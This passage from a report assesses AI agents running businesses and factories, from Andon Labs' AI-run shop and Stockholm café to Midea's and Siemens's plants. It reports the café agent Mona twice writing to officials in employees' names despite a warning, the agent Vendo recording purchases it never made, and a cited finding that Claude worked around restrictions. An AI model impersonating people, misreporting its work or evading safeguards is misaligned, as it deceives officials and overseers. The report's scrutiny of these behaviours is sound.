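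Andon's staff may have influenced the decision even more than that. LobsterBlog, a newsletter that cites a report in TIME, writes that Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after an Andon manager made clear that this was the desired outcome. Reports also disagree about how Luna had handled the lateness before then. Stan describes months of warnings and extra training, while etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning.

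Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Petersson sees the case as an example of a persistent weakness in agents, which often fail to act unless someone prompts them. In a separate incident in July, an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

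If one operator ran both lathes at the fittings plant, a 91-minute delay would reduce output by about 95 fittings. The plant has spare capacity for only 76 a day, so it couldn't catch up the next day. If the operator were late for three shifts in four, the plant couldn't meet its monthly target, however well the agent planned everything else.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon's second shop-sized experiment, a café in Stockholm, opened on April 18, 2026, with a budget of just over $21,000. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes how an agent called Mona set up the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also hired two baristas and gave them instructions on Slack, often outside working hours. The café still passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to *Anthropic's office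 launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The main obstacle was that Mona couldn't obtain BankID, the digital identity Swedes use for most official business. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona chose suppliers that didn't require BankID, and signed a three-year electricity contract for that reason without comparing prices. When applying for outdoor seating, Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they returned the application for correction. When applying for an alcohol licence, it wrote to officials in the name of an Andon employee. After a warning, Mona promised to stop, but soon sent another message in a different employee's name.

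Mona also ordered supplies badly. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. It missed bakeries' deadlines on some days and ordered far too much bread on others. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs adds that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

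In its first three weeks or so, the café sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, or about $250 a day. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them curious about the AI. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. Even at $10 each, those would bring in less than $100, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full day. On many days, the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

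By then, the café had almost no food. Mona had noticed in the summer that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

### Why the businesses did badly

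Some of the failures came from lost memory. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a business produces far more than that in a few months. Andon's Hanna Petersson told Brooks that once old orders drop out of the window, Mona forgets having placed them. That could explain repeated orders. A fairly simple harness could prevent them by listing current stock and recent orders before each purchase.

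Luna's failure to apply its attendance policy is a harder case. The agent could find the policy when told to look, so the record had survived. But Luna never connected a late arrival with a rule it had written months before. A longer memory wouldn't necessarily fix that. A harness could bring up the policy whenever an employee clocked in late, but someone would first have to realize that lateness needed a reminder, and the same would be true of every other rule in the shop.

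Weak judgement seems a better explanation for the pastries. If a bun costs the café $1 and sells for $4, an extra bun is worth ordering when it has more than a 25% chance of selling, so the most profitable order will leave some buns unsold on most days. Mona reduced the waste to zero but also lost the sales, including the coffee that people would have bought with their buns. Luna also seems to have shown poor judgement in charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, since customers could check the price on their phones.

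Leniency towards staff may also reduce profit. Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more profit in Andon's tests, according to etailment. A harsher manager wouldn't necessarily have saved the shop, though, because even perfect attendance wouldn't have brought in more customers.

The sites and products probably explain much of the losses. People at Andon had found the premises before either agent took over. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) describes a visitor who walked past the café twice because the sign was easy to miss. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* says a New York Times reporter found empty windows, no signs outside and many candles at the San Francisco shop. An agent can order a sign or sell fewer candles, so the location is only partly to blame. No human manager ran a similar shop on the same terms, so nobody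 can say how much of the losses was the agents' fault.

It is also tempting to blame older or cheaper models, since Andon has changed them several times.

| Business | When | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Office vending machine | From about mid-2025 | Claude |
| Andon Market | Opening, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Andon Market | At the time of the dismissal | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Andon Market | The July lateness incident | Claude Fable 5 |
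| Stockholm café | Spring 2026 | Google's Gemini |
| Stockholm café | By November 2026 | A newer OpenAI model |

According to Andon's post, which Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* reproduces, Opus 4.8 made the dismissal decision. Several news reports instead name Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna started with. The post adds that most models would have done the same as Opus 4.8. Andon replayed the case with seven leading models. The July incident happened with Fable 5, a stronger model, so upgrading the model did not by itself fix the passivity.

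The café's sales were much lower in November than in spring, but this is weak evidence against the OpenAI model because it took over after the café had lost its novelty and, apparently, stopped selling fresh food. Still, the model hadn't put pastries back on the menu by November, although customers kept asking for them. Newer models have made good profits in simulated supply chains, where they don't have to attract customers.

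### What Andon's staff did

Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but their employees and Andon's staff gave every kind of help a factory agent might receive.

| Kind of help | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical work | Serving customers, stocking shelves, making coffee |
| Legal signatures | Signing the shop's lease, employing every worker, completing steps that needed BankID |
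| Approval | Reviewing the dismissal before carrying it out |
| Advice | Helping with permits, telling Luna to look for its policy, explaining that eggs explode |
| Rescue | Repairing broken software, stepping in when Luna overlooked labour law |

Andon also runs a guardrail system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks them. Andon guarantees the workers' pay even if Luna runs out of money. A factory owner would need similar arrangements, and the shop's balance doesn't include their cost.

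Despite these interventions, Luna seems to have made most of the shop's daily decisions. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, says that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, such as ordering tinned seafood and changing the staff schedule. It says that Luna turns to Andon when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but a person checking the café's orders would probably have stopped the one for 6,000 napkins.

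The trials suggest that current models can do many management tasks, including hiring, finding suppliers and applying for permits. They are weaker evidence that models can combine these tasks to run a business. Andon's staff supplied the judgement in the dismissal by noticing the problem, directing Luna to the rule and deciding whether to act on its answer.

### What carries over to a factory

A new factory requires much of the work that Luna and Mona did, such as finding contractors, hiring people and getting permits. The agent running it would also have to recall its own decisions, such as February's switch to cheaper brass, without anyone telling it to search its memory.

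An agent with many jobs may also lose track of what it has already done. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists gave another Andon agent, Vendo, dozens of requests at once. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo lost several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. The same mistake with a brass order would stop both lathes, because brass takes ten working days to arrive.

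Ordering errors would cost more in a factory too. Unwanted napkins waste little money, but the plant uses 200 bars of brass a month at about $40 each, so an extra zero on a month's order would commit it to $80,000 instead of $8,000. But the plant always needs the same bar, so a limit in the harness could easily catch that error. Mona's orders varied much more, so it would be harder to write a rule that catches mistakes like the canned tomatoes.

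The factory is easier to run than a shop in one respect: it doesn't have to guess what passers-by will want, because customers for fittings send a drawing and order months of production in advance. But such customers are few and know exactly what they need. A café that runs out of buns loses a few sales, but a plant whose threads are slightly too large may lose its only customer, and friendly messages won't help if the customer's inspector has measured the parts.

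The trials also provide little evidence of how an agent would handle a process that goes wrong within minutes. In April, Mona read messages and made decisions about every 30 minutes, according to Business Today. The plant makes about 31 fittings in that time, and a badly set tool could ruin all of them. Alarms could activate the agent sooner if someone had decided in advance which measurements should trigger them.

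Forgetting a safety rule is also more dangerous around machines. Suppose the agent tells operators to cut the power before clearing chips from a lathe, then stops checking whether they do. The plant might run for months without an accident, and the first sign of the lapse could be a crushed hand. A human supervisor walking past would probably notice sooner that operators were leaving the power on, even without remembering the written rule.

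Mona's use of colleagues' names suggests a further risk, that an agent will try to get around safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent trying to deliver 500 fittings a day might likewise look for a way to keep a lathe running despite a faulty door sensor, so the plant should not give the agent access to its safety circuit.

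## Work that needs hands and unwritten know-how

An agent's instructions must be detailed enough for an operator to make the fittings correctly. This is simple when a manual covers the job, but machinists never write down much of what they know, so a model trained mostly on text may not have learned it.

### What machinists don't write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use without putting it into words. Karvonen, who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines, thinks a lack of it in the training data is the obvious reason for the models' poor machining plans. Machinists find it quicker to show an apprentice what to do at the machine than to document every decision. Programmers don't record all their reasoning either, but instead of a metal part they leave behind code and a history of every change to it, and a model can learn from both.

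The part in Karvonen's test was a brass rod 3/16 of an inch (4.8 mm) thick and more than ten times as long as it was thick. Such a rod bends and vibrates under the tool. The textbook remedy is to support its free end, but the pressure of the support can bow soft brass this thin. Karvonen would instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut it to size in one deep pass, so the uncut metal keeps the rod stiff. Mentors teach this trick, although it contradicts the usual guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Pro never suggested it.

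Some know-how is hard to record. Karvonen points out that a fingertip can easily feel a step of 0.001 inch (0.025 mm) on a surface, which no video would show. That step is half the tolerance on the fitting's diameter, so filming machinists all day would miss differences that matter.

Practice is also harder to arrange than in programming. Models got better at writing code partly by making huge numbers of attempts that a computer could check within seconds, but a badly machined part may show up only as a slightly higher failure rate years later. Practice can be expensive too. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage as a beginner and cost employers tens of thousands more by working slowly. Simulators could provide cheap practice in machining, but many other processes lack good simulators. Karvonen also suspects that models trained in simulators would resemble the engineers machinists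 complain about, who know the formulas but not what a real workshop can do.

Binder answers that office work also depends on tacit knowledge, so an AI able to do every remote job would have to be good at acquiring it. Such an AI could also learn from many machines at once and copy what it learned. This argument concerns a future system, but Binder's other two points apply today. Sensors can partly replace touch, and engineers can redesign a process to require less skill. Automatic screwdriving stations, for example, detect a crossed thread from the turning force, so nobody has to feel for it.

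### A new tool and a noisy cut

Suppose an operator with no machining experience is replacing a worn cutting tip on one of the lathes, with an agent giving instructions through an earpiece. The operator loosens a screw, takes out the old tip, cleans its seat, puts in the new tip and tightens the screw. An experienced operator would also press on the tip to feel whether it rocks, because a brass chip underneath can tilt it. If the chip holds the cutting edge 0.05 mm too far from the centre of the bar, the diameter of the fittings comes out 0.10 mm too large, twice what the tolerance allows.

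The agent can't feel whether the tip rocks, but it can ask the operator. With a screwdriver that clicks at the right force, no one has to judge tightness. A probe inside the lathe can measure where the cutting edge is, and the first fitting provides a second check. The plant could also buy holders that someone loads and measures at a bench, so the operator only has to click them into place. Binder's reply seems right for this job, because almost everything the agent needs is in the toolmaker's instructions.

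Chatter is harder to diagnose because other faults also make noise. It starts when the tool or the bar flexes and the tool leaves small waves in the surface. On the next turn the tool cuts into those waves, which can make it vibrate more, until the lathe howls and the fitting comes out rippled. An unbalanced chuck at 2,980 turns a minute shakes about 50 times a second, and slowing the spindle by 10% lowers that frequency by 10%. Chatter usually has a much higher pitch, which depends on the stiffness and weight of whatever is vibrating and changes little with speed. To tell chatter from an unbalanced chuck, an agent with a microphone could ask the operator to slow the spindle, then listen for a change in pitch.

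It would then have to find out what is flexing. The tool may stick out too far, the clamp may be weak or a bearing may be worn. A good first try is to shorten the exposed part of the tool from 40 mm to 30 mm. Stiffness falls with the cube of the length, so this would make the tool about 2.4 times as stiff, or (40 ÷ 30)³. The bar itself could also be flexing. It sticks out 50 mm and is 18 mm thick, a ratio of 2.8, and Karvonen's rule of thumb is to take special care above 3.

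A machinist who knows the lathe might recognize a weak clamp from the sound. The agent can find the cause by elimination, but every trial uses up brass and time, and each lathe has only about an hour a day to spare. A microphone lets the agent hear the chatter, but the agent still has to work out which of five causes to try first, and it will learn this slowly in a plant where chatter occurs only a few times a year.

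### Connecting to a robot dog

Instead of directing a person, a model can control a robot. Anthropic has tested how well language models do this, starting with an off-the-shelf robot dog. In August 2025, two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts had to connect to the dog's sensors, write software to steer it, track its position, and program it to find a beach ball and bring it back. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1. The model couldn't do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the dog.

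Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. Opus took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. Opus also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

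Opus failed at the last step, bringing the ball back, as the human teams' programs had. It got the robot dog behind the ball but didn't control the push well enough. People steering the dog by hand had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the dog was capable of the task.

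The tasks Opus finished resemble the work of setting up a new camera or gauge in a plant, where a technician finds the right software, connects the device and checks the signal. They don't show that Opus can move a machine precisely, because the robot dog's own controller handled its legs throughout.

### Closer to the motors

In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of robots, mostly in simulation. The robots included a dog with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 and an arm with a gripper. Depending on the test, a model could set the forces or movements itself, write a program to do so, train a small neural network by trial and error, or give commands to an existing controller. The scores in the table use different scales, so they show only roughly where the models succeeded and failed.

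| What the model did | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Gave orders to a walking controller | 11 navigation tasks with the dog | 54 points out of 100 |
| Wrote a program to control the joints | Keeping the dog balanced | Nearly two seconds |
| Wrote a program or trained a network | Getting the humanoid to stand up | No successes |
| Chose each movement of the arm | 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove | 5.5% completed |

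The arm gives the cleanest comparison, because the models also tried the same 40 tasks with help from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better with the VLA than alone, but worse than the VLA did unsupervised, because the language model overruled good proposals. Claude Mythos Preview, the best at controlling the arm directly, interfered more than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did, and this hurt its performance more.

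Supervision helped when the task was new. On three tasks that the VLA never completed by itself, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. This suggests that a factory could use the VLA for routine work and have the language model take over when something unfamiliar happens. But the language model would have to recognize when to take over, and in these tests it often didn't.

Small aids made a large difference. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to find out what was at a point and how far away it was. A compass gave a similar benefit to models trying to steer the dog. Extra reasoning time seldom helped. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked a sense of position and direction, much like the models that lost track of which end of a part was in the clamp.

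In a few trials with a real robot dog, no model could steer it through one full lap of an office corridor using camera images. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it.

Results are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4 got a combined score of 0.115 on most of the tests, while Mythos Preview got 0.389. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the study.

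### A slow model and a fast one

Speed is the other reason for dividing the work. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. The language models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while waiting for each command. They kept the simulation running for the arm because it can't fall over.

Robot developers therefore often combine a slow model with a fast one. The slow model interprets the scene, chooses the next step and issues an instruction such as "put the fitting in the left tray". The fast model turns that instruction into movements and adjusts them many times a second. A fitting that slips from a gripper falls 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so only the fast model could react in time. The slow model can identify why fittings keep slipping, and at one fitting every 57.6 seconds, it would have time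 to make a decision about each one.

The fast model then supplies the dexterity, just as a trained detector supplies the skill of finding scratches. Setting up the fast model is now partly ordinary computer work. Since October, companies have been able to upload recordings of a task, adapt a robot model to it and run the result over the internet, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). A general-purpose model working as an agent could do all of that, but someone still has to guide a robot through the task to make the recordings.

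### Robots on production lines

Robots with learned skills have worked in factories long enough to produce useful numbers, though nearly all of them come from the companies involved. The table draws on Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, AGIBOT (2026), Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) and Physical Intelligence (2026). The last row is from a warehouse.

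| Site | Task | Time worked | Success | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, US | Placing sheet metal for welding | Over 1,250 hours in 11 months | Not published (target above 99%) | Not published (target zero per shift) |
| ZhaoFeng, China | Loading bearing parts | About 1,000 hours in a year | Above 98% | Not published |
| Longcheer, China | Putting tablets into test equipment | Over 64 hours in six days | 99.99% | Not published |
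| Xiaomi, China | Sorting covers for car consoles | 8 hours | Not published | Not published |
| Ultra's customer, US | Packing online orders | One full shift | 96.4% of the work done autonomously | Remote staff stepped in, number not published |

The Longcheer result is the strongest. In a livestreamed test, AGIBOT's robots performed 64,828 tasks on an active production line with a 99.99% success rate, or about six failures. They had practised on a secondary line since December, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. For an earlier deployment, AGIBOT reported "minimal human intervention" without giving a number.

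A success rate doesn't measure how often people helped. *Habilis-β* (2026) argues that developers should instead report tasks per hour and the average time between interventions, because what matters in use is whether the robot can keep working without help. If the warehouse figure refers to time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Someone who took over once could do other work for the rest of the shift, but someone who had to step in fifty times for 20 seconds each would need to stay available throughout.

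The only clear report in these sources of work done without human intervention comes from tests, not production. According to The Robot Report, the company Generalist says its GEN-1 model sorted car parts into kits for more than an hour and serviced over 200 robot vacuum cleaners in a row without help.

At the fittings plant, a robot could take each piece after cutting off, turn it round and clamp it for the second thread. With 500 pieces a day, a 98% success rate would mean ten failures a day, each needing a person nearby. At 99.99% there would be one a month. The robot might also be slower than a person. ZhaoFeng's robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. If the lathe's 100 seconds per fitting include 15 for loading by hand, using the robot would increase the total to at least 120 seconds, and the two lathes would make at most 480 fittings a day.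 The robot could make up the shortfall by working slightly longer than people do, if nothing broke down.

All this is handling, the operator's simplest job, and the robots needed preparation for each version of it. ZhaoFeng's robots couldn't hold the parts steadily until they had done about 15,000 rounds of grasp training. They now handle parts with holes 80 to 120 mm wide, far larger than a brass fitting. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that even BMW's factory had to add safety barriers and improve its 5G coverage. It also reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they hadn't seen before, up from 9% without training on a large set of human behaviour. That is a big improvement, but a plant couldn't use a robot that fails almost half the time in unfamiliar places.

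Humanoid robots are doing a wider range of factory jobs. The success rate of Xiaomi's robots at an assembly station rose from 90.2% in March to 98% within months, one percentage point below the rate for people, according to Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*. At BMW, Figure's newer robot has moved from sheet metal to sequencing parts, which Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes as a more complex job.

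### Does a robot need to feel?

Rodney Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, doubts that this progress will lead to general dexterity. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human skill depends on touch, and that most developers don't collect the touch data needed to teach it. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In one laboratory video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numb, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long.

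Brooks also explains why training on enormous amounts of data worked for speech and images but may not work for robot hands. Speech and image systems learned from signals that engineers had spent decades learning to record, send and replay while preserving what people need to understand them. Nobody has done the same for touch, so robots learn from video or from people steering them by remote control, and both omit most of what a hand feels. Brooks predicted that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

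But the woman did light the match. Binder notes that people with permanently numb hands learn to guide them by eye, and that people with simple metal hooks for hands can farm and weld. Without touch, many jobs are slower but still possible. Factories can also measure the specific force that matters for a job. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes robots already working in a Shanghai factory that use cameras and force readings to push memory cards into servers.

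Robots have also done some of the tasks that Brooks cited. The roboticist Benjie Holson listed fifteen challenges for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, Physical Intelligence solved a series of such challenges by adapting its latest model. According to Binder, the company completed most of Holson's list with cameras and simple grippers, although a harder list was still unsolved.

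These successes count against Brooks's objection more for single tasks than for general dexterity, because the developers trained the model for the challenges. Brooks was mainly objecting to the idea of a humanoid that could take over any manual job without changes to the job. A fittings plant only needs a robot that can repeat a few movements thousands of times, and it can choose trays, grippers and clamps to suit that robot. The objection is much stronger for work that is different every time.

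### Cables, repairs and installation

Cables are hard for machines to handle because they bend unpredictably. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires for a car, but Binder knows of none that can route a whole bundle from end to end. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to assemble wiring in car factories for at least eight years. Narrower jobs are more feasible. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss robot maker, announced that its two-armed system had reached 98% reliability in a manufacturer's cable-handling test. The company said the goal was 90% and that five other start-ups had missed the targets.

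Repairs combine several of these problems. A mechanic may have to reach behind a panel and find a connector by feel, or brace against the machine to loosen a bolt. Binder expects such blind work to be among the last that robots take over, and suggests avoiding much of it by replacing whole modules and repairing them later at a bench. If the plant kept a spare spindle and a mechanic could install it in four hours, the plant would fall 106 fittings behind, compared with 424 during a two-day bearing repair. It would catch up in a day and a half, but the spare would be in storage most of the time.

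When a person does the physical work for an AI agent, reaching behind a machine's panel is easy, and the hard part is diagnosing the fault. A mechanic who turns a lathe's spindle by hand can feel a rough bearing. A beginner can feel it too, but may not know how rough is too rough. The agent could have the beginner turn the spindle of a healthy lathe for comparison, or use a vibration sensor and compare the reading with last month's.

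Installation happens once, so there is little chance to learn from mistakes. Levelling a lathe is the easy part for an AI agent to direct, because the operator can read a precision level aloud while adjusting the feet. Running cable and air lines through a building is less predictable, and the agent would do better to hire an electrician and a millwright. If the millwright notices that the floor is too thin to keep the lathe level, the plant gets a lathe that holds its tolerance because of the millwright's judgement rather than the agent's.

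## Factories that already use AI agents

Once someone has levelled the lathes and tested the programs, a plant can run for hours with nobody inside. If the fittings plant bought automatic bar feeders and an arm to turn each piece round, its two lathes could cut 72 fittings an hour overnight, or 1,152 in 16 hours, unless a tool broke or chips jammed the conveyor. They would run the same kind of fixed programs as by day. None of this needs a language model, because people made the decisions beforehand, when they designed the fitting, chose the tools and wrote the programs. A factory that runs unattended is therefore clearly automated, but this is weak evidence that any one system could plan a factory or fix its problems.

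### Unstaffed lines

In Guangzhou, the Chinese electronics company TCL assembles air conditioners in a dark workshop with no workers on the line. It finishes one every seven seconds, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Conventional robots have done this kind of fast, repetitive assembly for decades. The site also runs more than 2,000 AI agents, but the main job Xinhua mentions for them is inspection, which includes finding refrigerant leaks with infrared sensors.

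Much of this description comes from TCL's own manager, and Xinhua is a state news agency. A line that ran at the seven-second pace all year would make 4.5 million units, but TCL expects about four million from the whole site in 2026, so the line must stop or run more slowly for part of the year.

"Dark" factories can still have staff. Spegele's Wall Street Journal article *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy* cites state media on one of the steelmaker Baosteel's, where three operators watch dozens of screens. A deputy director says that AI has cut interventions from one every three minutes to one every 30 minutes, or from 160 to 16 over eight hours. This figure also comes from a company, but it at least measures how often people intervene.

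The number of agents is a poor guide to what they can do. Global Times' *Firms unveil large models, agents at WMC in Hefei* (2026) reports the carmaker Chery's claim that its employees have created over 5,000 "digital employees", which complete more than 14,000 tasks a day, or fewer than three each on average.

### How far published systems have got

Most published industrial agents haven't reached a working plant. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, searched 2,341 publications for agents that use a language model or another broadly trained model to make decisions. They kept 88 that described a system people had built or tried out, and rated each on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. Three quarters were at levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration. Only eight, or 9.1%, were at levels 7 to 9.

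Even those eight may not be factories in daily operation. The top band begins at the prototype stage, and the largest group of papers covers power grids, computer networks, transport and similar systems. Only 19 of the 88 papers deal with controlling production.

Henkel and colleagues also recorded each system's purpose, allowing several purposes per paper. The table compares the share of papers for each purpose with the shares in an earlier survey of conventional software agents.

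| Purpose | Agents with language or similar models | Conventional agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting users | 30.9% | 0% |
| Improving processes | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| Diagnosing faults | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Control | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Planning | 6.5% | 35.6% |
| Scheduling | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Dispatching | 4.3% | 13.6% |

The newer agents mostly advise people, watch equipment and suggest improvements. Henkel and colleagues think unreliable output may be one reason so few plan production. They also consider conventional algorithms better for well-defined calculations such as scheduling, so some of the decline may be because engineers are choosing those algorithms instead. Only three of the 88 systems could negotiate, which a buying agent would have to do every month.

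The survey's search ended in September 2025, before the current models came out, and companies may prefer to keep working systems secret, so the survey probably misses some real deployments. Most of the evidence for those deployments comes from news reports and the companies themselves.

### Midea's washing-machine plant

In August 2025, the World Record Certification Agency certified a plant owned by the appliance maker Midea in Jingzhou, central China, as the world's first AI agent factory. *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification* (Dou, 2025) reports that the plant has 14 agents working in 38 "scenarios", including energy, production, quality and maintenance. A central scheduler, which Midea calls the factory brain, coordinates the agents.

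The agency inspected the site, audited the technology and checked data, according to Metrology News' *World’s First Intelligent Agent Factory Defines Self-Optimizing Smart Manufacturing*. But the agency certifies records, and a record for being first doesn't establish how often the agents are right. It also certified a Midea cooker hood that clears smoke from a height of 800 mm, according to a press release carried by Mammoth Times (2025).

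KrASIA's *Midea’s “AI agent factory” signals a new model for global manufacturing* describes a station where different models of dryer arrive in mixed order. A planning agent identifies each model from images and adjusts the screw-tightening program, and a conventional robot drives the screws. This is useful, but a barcode on each dryer could also identify the model, so the task requires little judgement.

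For some quality checks, a worker wears a headset with a camera. The agents fetch the drawing, compare it with the images and return a result. Midea says this has cut an initial check from 15 minutes to 30 seconds. Four such checks a day would save the fittings plant 58 minutes, about as much as the spare time on one lathe. This would be worthwhile only if the quick check caught as many faults as the slow one, but Midea reports only the time saved.

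The best evidence of integration comes from the moulding workshop. A humanoid robot carries a moulded washing-machine drum to an inspection station, where a 3D camera measures it. If the drum fails, the quality agent works with the process and maintenance agents to adjust the moulding machine, so an inspection result can change production without a person passing it on. This is a short chain of cause and effect, like correcting the lathe when the fittings get too wide. Connecting worn tools with a purchase made a month earlier is much harder. The robot had also completed only staged testing in the workshop, and Dou reports that Midea's technology chief considered large-scale use of humanoids still exploratory.

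It is unclear how much of the agents' work people approve at Jingzhou, but a sister plant gives some idea. At Midea's air-conditioner factory in Guangzhou, several agents prepare the line for the next product and staff spend five minutes confirming the arrangements, according to 王 (2026), in *全工序AI智能体进厂！“广东造”智数生态加速出海*. Previously, workers had to start checking everything by hand half an hour ahead.

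Midea says efficiency at its Jingzhou plant rose by over 80%. The plant's manager told reporters that tasks that once took hours now take minutes. The gain seems to be in the tasks the agents took over, not in the factory's output. If staff had spent 5% of their time on those tasks, an 80% cut would free only 4% of their time.

The plant was also highly automated before it had these agents. In a 2022 release on PR Newswire, Midea credited flexible automation and more than 2,000 digital projects there with raising labour productivity by 52% and cutting production lead time by 25%. GSMA's *5G Ushers in New Era for Manufacturing* describes robots, live monitoring and AI quality checks at the plant, all connected by a 5G network. A fair measure of what the agents added would have to use the already automated plant as its baseline.

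Independent reporting doesn't confirm the productivity gains. Spegele describes the plant's robots and agents but cites the company as the source for the gains. Midea also reports that revenue per employee grew by almost 40% between 2015 and 2024, or about 4% a year, but that figure covers the whole company and the period ends before the certificate was issued.

Midea has since copied the approach to an air-conditioner plant in Thailand. Midea (2026) reports that the plant uses 13 agents and has cut order lead times by 43%, customer complaints by 32% and defects by half. Results from a second plant are better evidence than results from a single showcase, but the same programme also introduced virtual-reality training and a new quality procedure, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the agents.

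Midea expects AI to save about $129 million across the group in 2026, according to *China's Manufacturers Take AI From Office to Factory Floor for Bigger Savings* (Wang, 2026). The head of Midea's digital arm warned that AI gives worse results when a company's data are incomplete. That would be a problem at the fittings plant, where an operator may take 30 bars of brass without recording it.

The Jingzhou plant is therefore evidence that many agents and specialized systems can together cover a range of narrow tasks, but not that one general-purpose model could do them all. The evidence for integration is limited to short chains of tasks, such as the one in the moulding workshop. The plant can make up to 15 million machines a year, but its output doesn't show how dependable the agents are, because it was already making washing machines before they arrived. Midea's headline figures don't include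 how often staff have to overrule the agents.

### A circuit-board factory in Erlangen

Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA are trying to connect more of the decisions made in a single factory, Siemens's electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany. IIoT World's *What Does a Fully AI-Driven Factory Look Like?*, an article sponsored by Siemens, describes plans to link simulation, maintenance and production software across the whole site. In October 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the companies had shown the first tools at Erlangen, but that a fully autonomous factory was still a goal.

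One tool helps the plant handle rush orders, which can disrupt many other orders because the plant makes more than a thousand products a year. According to NVIDIA (2026), agents collect information on costs, supplies, existing orders and each line's setup, then simulate the possible plans. Conventional software calculates the consequences. Kommersant notes that a person makes the final decision.

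A final human decision is a weak safeguard when an agent has chosen what the person sees. Suppose a customer of the fittings plant wants 1,000 extra fittings. The two lathes could make them in about 14 hours of overtime, or over 14 working days using their spare capacity of 76 a day. The plant could also delay another customer's order. An agent could simulate all three options and let the owner choose. But the extra fittings also need 20 more bars of brass. If the agent doesn't account for the brass, all three options may look feasible, and the owner will approve a plan that can't work.

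The other tool prepares inspection systems for circuit boards that don't exist yet. AI uses a board's digital design to create thousands of realistic images, some with defects, for training the inspection system. Siemens says this can reduce engineering work by up to 85% and time to market by up to 40%. Kommersant notes that the 40% figure applies only to preparing new products, not to the speed of the whole factory. NVIDIA claims cost savings of "up to 20%" for the planning system. All three figures are best cases from companies that sell the technology, so they are a poor guide to what a typical plant would gain.

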